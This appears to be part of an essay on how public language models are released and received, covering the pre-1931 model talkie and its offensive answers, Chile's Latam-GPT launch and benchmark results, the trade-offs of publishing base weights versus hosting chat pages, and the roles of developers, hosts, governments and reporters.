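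Filters are hardest to design for models that developers expect to offend people, such as those trained only on historical texts to reflect the knowledge and opinions of a period. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* explains that ordinary models can't forget what happened later. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tried two methods that avoid pretraining a new model. Giving a current model examples of old prose did not produce a consistent period style. Fine-tuning one produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively conclude that simulating past views reliably may require pretraining on texts of the time. If so, training the prejudices out of such a model would remove part of what historians want to study.

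Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They released a base version and a tuned version together in April 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, notes that the tuned version was for the public chat page. To avoid spoiling the experiment with modern chat transcripts, the team made its first instruction data from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. It then used preference training with Claude as the judge, which raised the model's instruction-following score from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The announcement describes no safety training but warns that the outputs can offend.

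The tuned version therefore answers questions, and some of its answers are racist or sexist. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, three doctoral students, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), describe asking it whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, and it answered that it would not. They argue that the chat format "dictates how the public will use it" and point to a Reddit thread in which people kept asking talkie to predict Hitler's rise. They also object that talkie's texts come mostly from a white, male elite, so a casual visitor may mistake one group's prejudice for what everybody believed in 1930. Farr had asked the team about its choice of texts five months before the release.

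After the release, the team added a filter that covers flagged replies with a notice and a "Show it anyway" button. Polay and colleagues think the notice should instead explain that the answer is incomplete and represents a narrow view of the past. This is a good suggestion, because the words "potentially inappropriate" don't explain why the model wrote the reply. But their evidence about casual visitors is limited. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares the model to an educated gentleman of the imperial era who is "full of bad ideas", so at least one reporter attributed the ideas to the period.

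The chat format probably makes the problem worse. A base model that continues a 1925 newspaper editorial produces a document with old opinions in it. The tuned version writes "I would not let", so the same opinions come from a character who seems to be talking to the visitor. For this kind of model, a completion box may suit the research better and unexpectedly offend fewer people.

The Universities of Zurich and Cologne are taking a more cautious approach with Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training texts stop at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. According to daily.dev, they plan to publish the data, checkpoints and code, with a "responsible access framework" for sensitive content. They have invited suggestions for the framework, according to SourcePulse's *history-llms*, so its terms were presumably still open. If the checkpoints are freely available, anyone could run the models at home,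 so the framework probably couldn't restrict much, though it could still govern what a hosted page shows.

### Latam-GPT: a launch without a public chatbot

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) tried to avoid having its model, Latam-GPT, compared with chatbots. President Gabriel Boric presented the model on 10 February 2026. *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) describes it as infrastructure for developers, companies and governments, "not a chatbot for direct public use". But the AFP news agency's report, which appeared in Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026) and Buenos Aires Times' *Latam-GPT* (2026), opened with "Move over ChatGPT".

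The agency's comparison had some basis in the model's name, which contains "GPT", and in earlier coverage. A year before, Valverde (2025), in *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power*, had reported that the model would match the one behind the original ChatGPT. Other outlets did pass on the official description. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) contrasts the model with commercial chatbots and calls it "foundational infrastructure".

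In press reports, the public reaction concerned money and independence. Alejandro Barros, an engineering professor at the University of Chile, told AFP that a model with a budget of $550,000 had "no chance" against the major ones. An academic quoted by La Tercera called it a valuable step that still depended on foreign infrastructure. Rivero doubted that governments would keep up their support but saw value in the training and research networks. The entrepreneur Roberto Musso welcomed the model for airline and retail customer service because it could handle regional slang.

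None of these reports mocks the model's answers. The simplest explanation is that critics had no finished chatbot to question, and the weights did not come out until June. Withholding a chat page prevents embarrassing screenshots, but it also makes a model harder for the public to judge and doesn't stop people from comparing it with ChatGPT. That July, CENIA's chief executive was still explaining to Bove (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*, why the project doesn't seek to compete.

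The Latam GPT project collected questions through a separate live chat called Copuchat. Florez (2026), the project's head of pretraining, reports in the slides *Latam GPT* that users across Latin America supplied material over six months, and that the team cleaned it into 2,000 questions and answers for a benchmark called Trueque. Giving the chat its own name and purpose seems a sensible way to gather data without presenting the chat as the product, although its web address did include "latamgpt".

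The version released on 1 June is named Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0. CENIA continued pretraining the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on about 297 billion tokens from the region and then instruction-tuned it. Florez's slides list DPO as a further stage, but LatamGPT's Hugging Face page showed only the instruction-tuned version that summer, so the released model is lightly tuned. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, by vgaraujov, a researcher who didn't want to wait for official scores, compared it with other tuned models in Spanish.

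| Test | LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (Latin American culture) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 |
| Trueque (Latin American culture) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (general knowledge and reasoning) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 |

LatamGPT knows slightly more about the region than Meta's assistant built from the same base model, but it does much worse on general tests. vgaraujov suspects that the extra pretraining made the model lose earlier knowledge. Florez's slides support this with an example of such forgetting, a fall from 73 to 63 per cent on the general-knowledge test MMLU. That fall may come from a trial run, because the slides then compare remedies. Either way, it would probably be a mistake to blame the low scores on incomplete assistant training.

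### Publishing weights and hosting a chat page

vgaraujov could not settle the matter because CENIA had not released the version from before instruction tuning. This is a strong argument for publishing base models. Without one, outsiders can't tell which stage of training caused a failure. Base models also let others adapt the work, and LatamGPT exists only because Meta published Llama's. Researchers who study refusals or historical language need models without an assistant's habits.

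The argument against public demos of base models is that they predictably confuse visitors. Defenders can reply that a demo lets people without expensive hardware inspect a model their taxes may have paid for. LatamGPT's weights alone need about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, so few citizens could check CENIA's claims at home.

Treating the release of weights and the opening of a chat page as separate decisions resolves much of this dispute. Weights mostly reach people who know what a base model is, but nobody can recall the weights after release, as Mistral found. A chat page reaches the general public within hours, though its host can close it the same day. Publishing base weights therefore requires a careful decision about misuse and a clear model card, while a chat page needs a model that can hold a conversation. A host that wants the public to meet a base model can use a completion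 box or a labelled comparison like BaseChat's.

The separation isn't complete, because anyone can put published weights behind a chat window, as Ortega did with LLaMA. Withholding base weights would avoid a fairly rare kind of embarrassment but lose most of their value for research. Dangerous capabilities would be a stronger reason to withhold a particular model, but they are a separate issue from public confusion.

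### Who should do what

A developer knows how its model was trained and should explain this in the first lines of every announcement, in words a newcomer understands. Linagora's phrase "raw model" was too vague. The developer should also ask the model the obvious questions before anyone else does. After a failure, it should name the exact version that ran, publish the prompts and settings where it can, and put the same questions to a better-tuned version. Taylor's account of Galactica came a year late. The developer can also ask the AI Incident Database to add the model's training stage to the entry on the failure.

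The host chooses the window, the template, the settings and the filters, and should take responsibility for them even if it didn't train the model. StudioRose95's *aaaaaaaaaaaaa* reproduces LatamGPT's full model card on a copy of the model. The card gives this responsibility to anyone who builds the model into a product, and warns against changing the chat template. One user reported that the model repeated the word "assistant" in a loop when used through an API, which looks more like a formatting fault than a lack of knowledge. A host that finds such a fault should say so publicly, because otherwise people will blame the developer.

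A sponsoring government should not announce planned applications as if they existed or claim more training than the model has had. Spain's record is mixed. Its December 2025 announcement plainly called the first ALIA-40b a base model, but also said the new version "has been aligned", while BSC-LT's card warned that alignment was incomplete. Three months later, the secretary of state for AI called ALIA "safe" and free of bias at an event held to correct its unsafe and biased answers. Governments should also settle the terms of access early. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) notes that Latam-GPT's agreement with Microsoft does not specify how others may use or modify the model.

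Reporters can't be expected to know how every model was trained, but they can ask. A report on a bad answer should give the model's full name, the prompt and the date, and the reporter should try the question more than once. Longo consulted academics about the cause, which took a paragraph and greatly improved the article. Details are easy to get wrong. Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026), for example, says that CENIA would train the model on 70 billion words, apparently a confusion with its 70 billion parameters. When a developer later establishes what went wrong, the outlet should add that to the original article, since people who look up the incident will find the article first.
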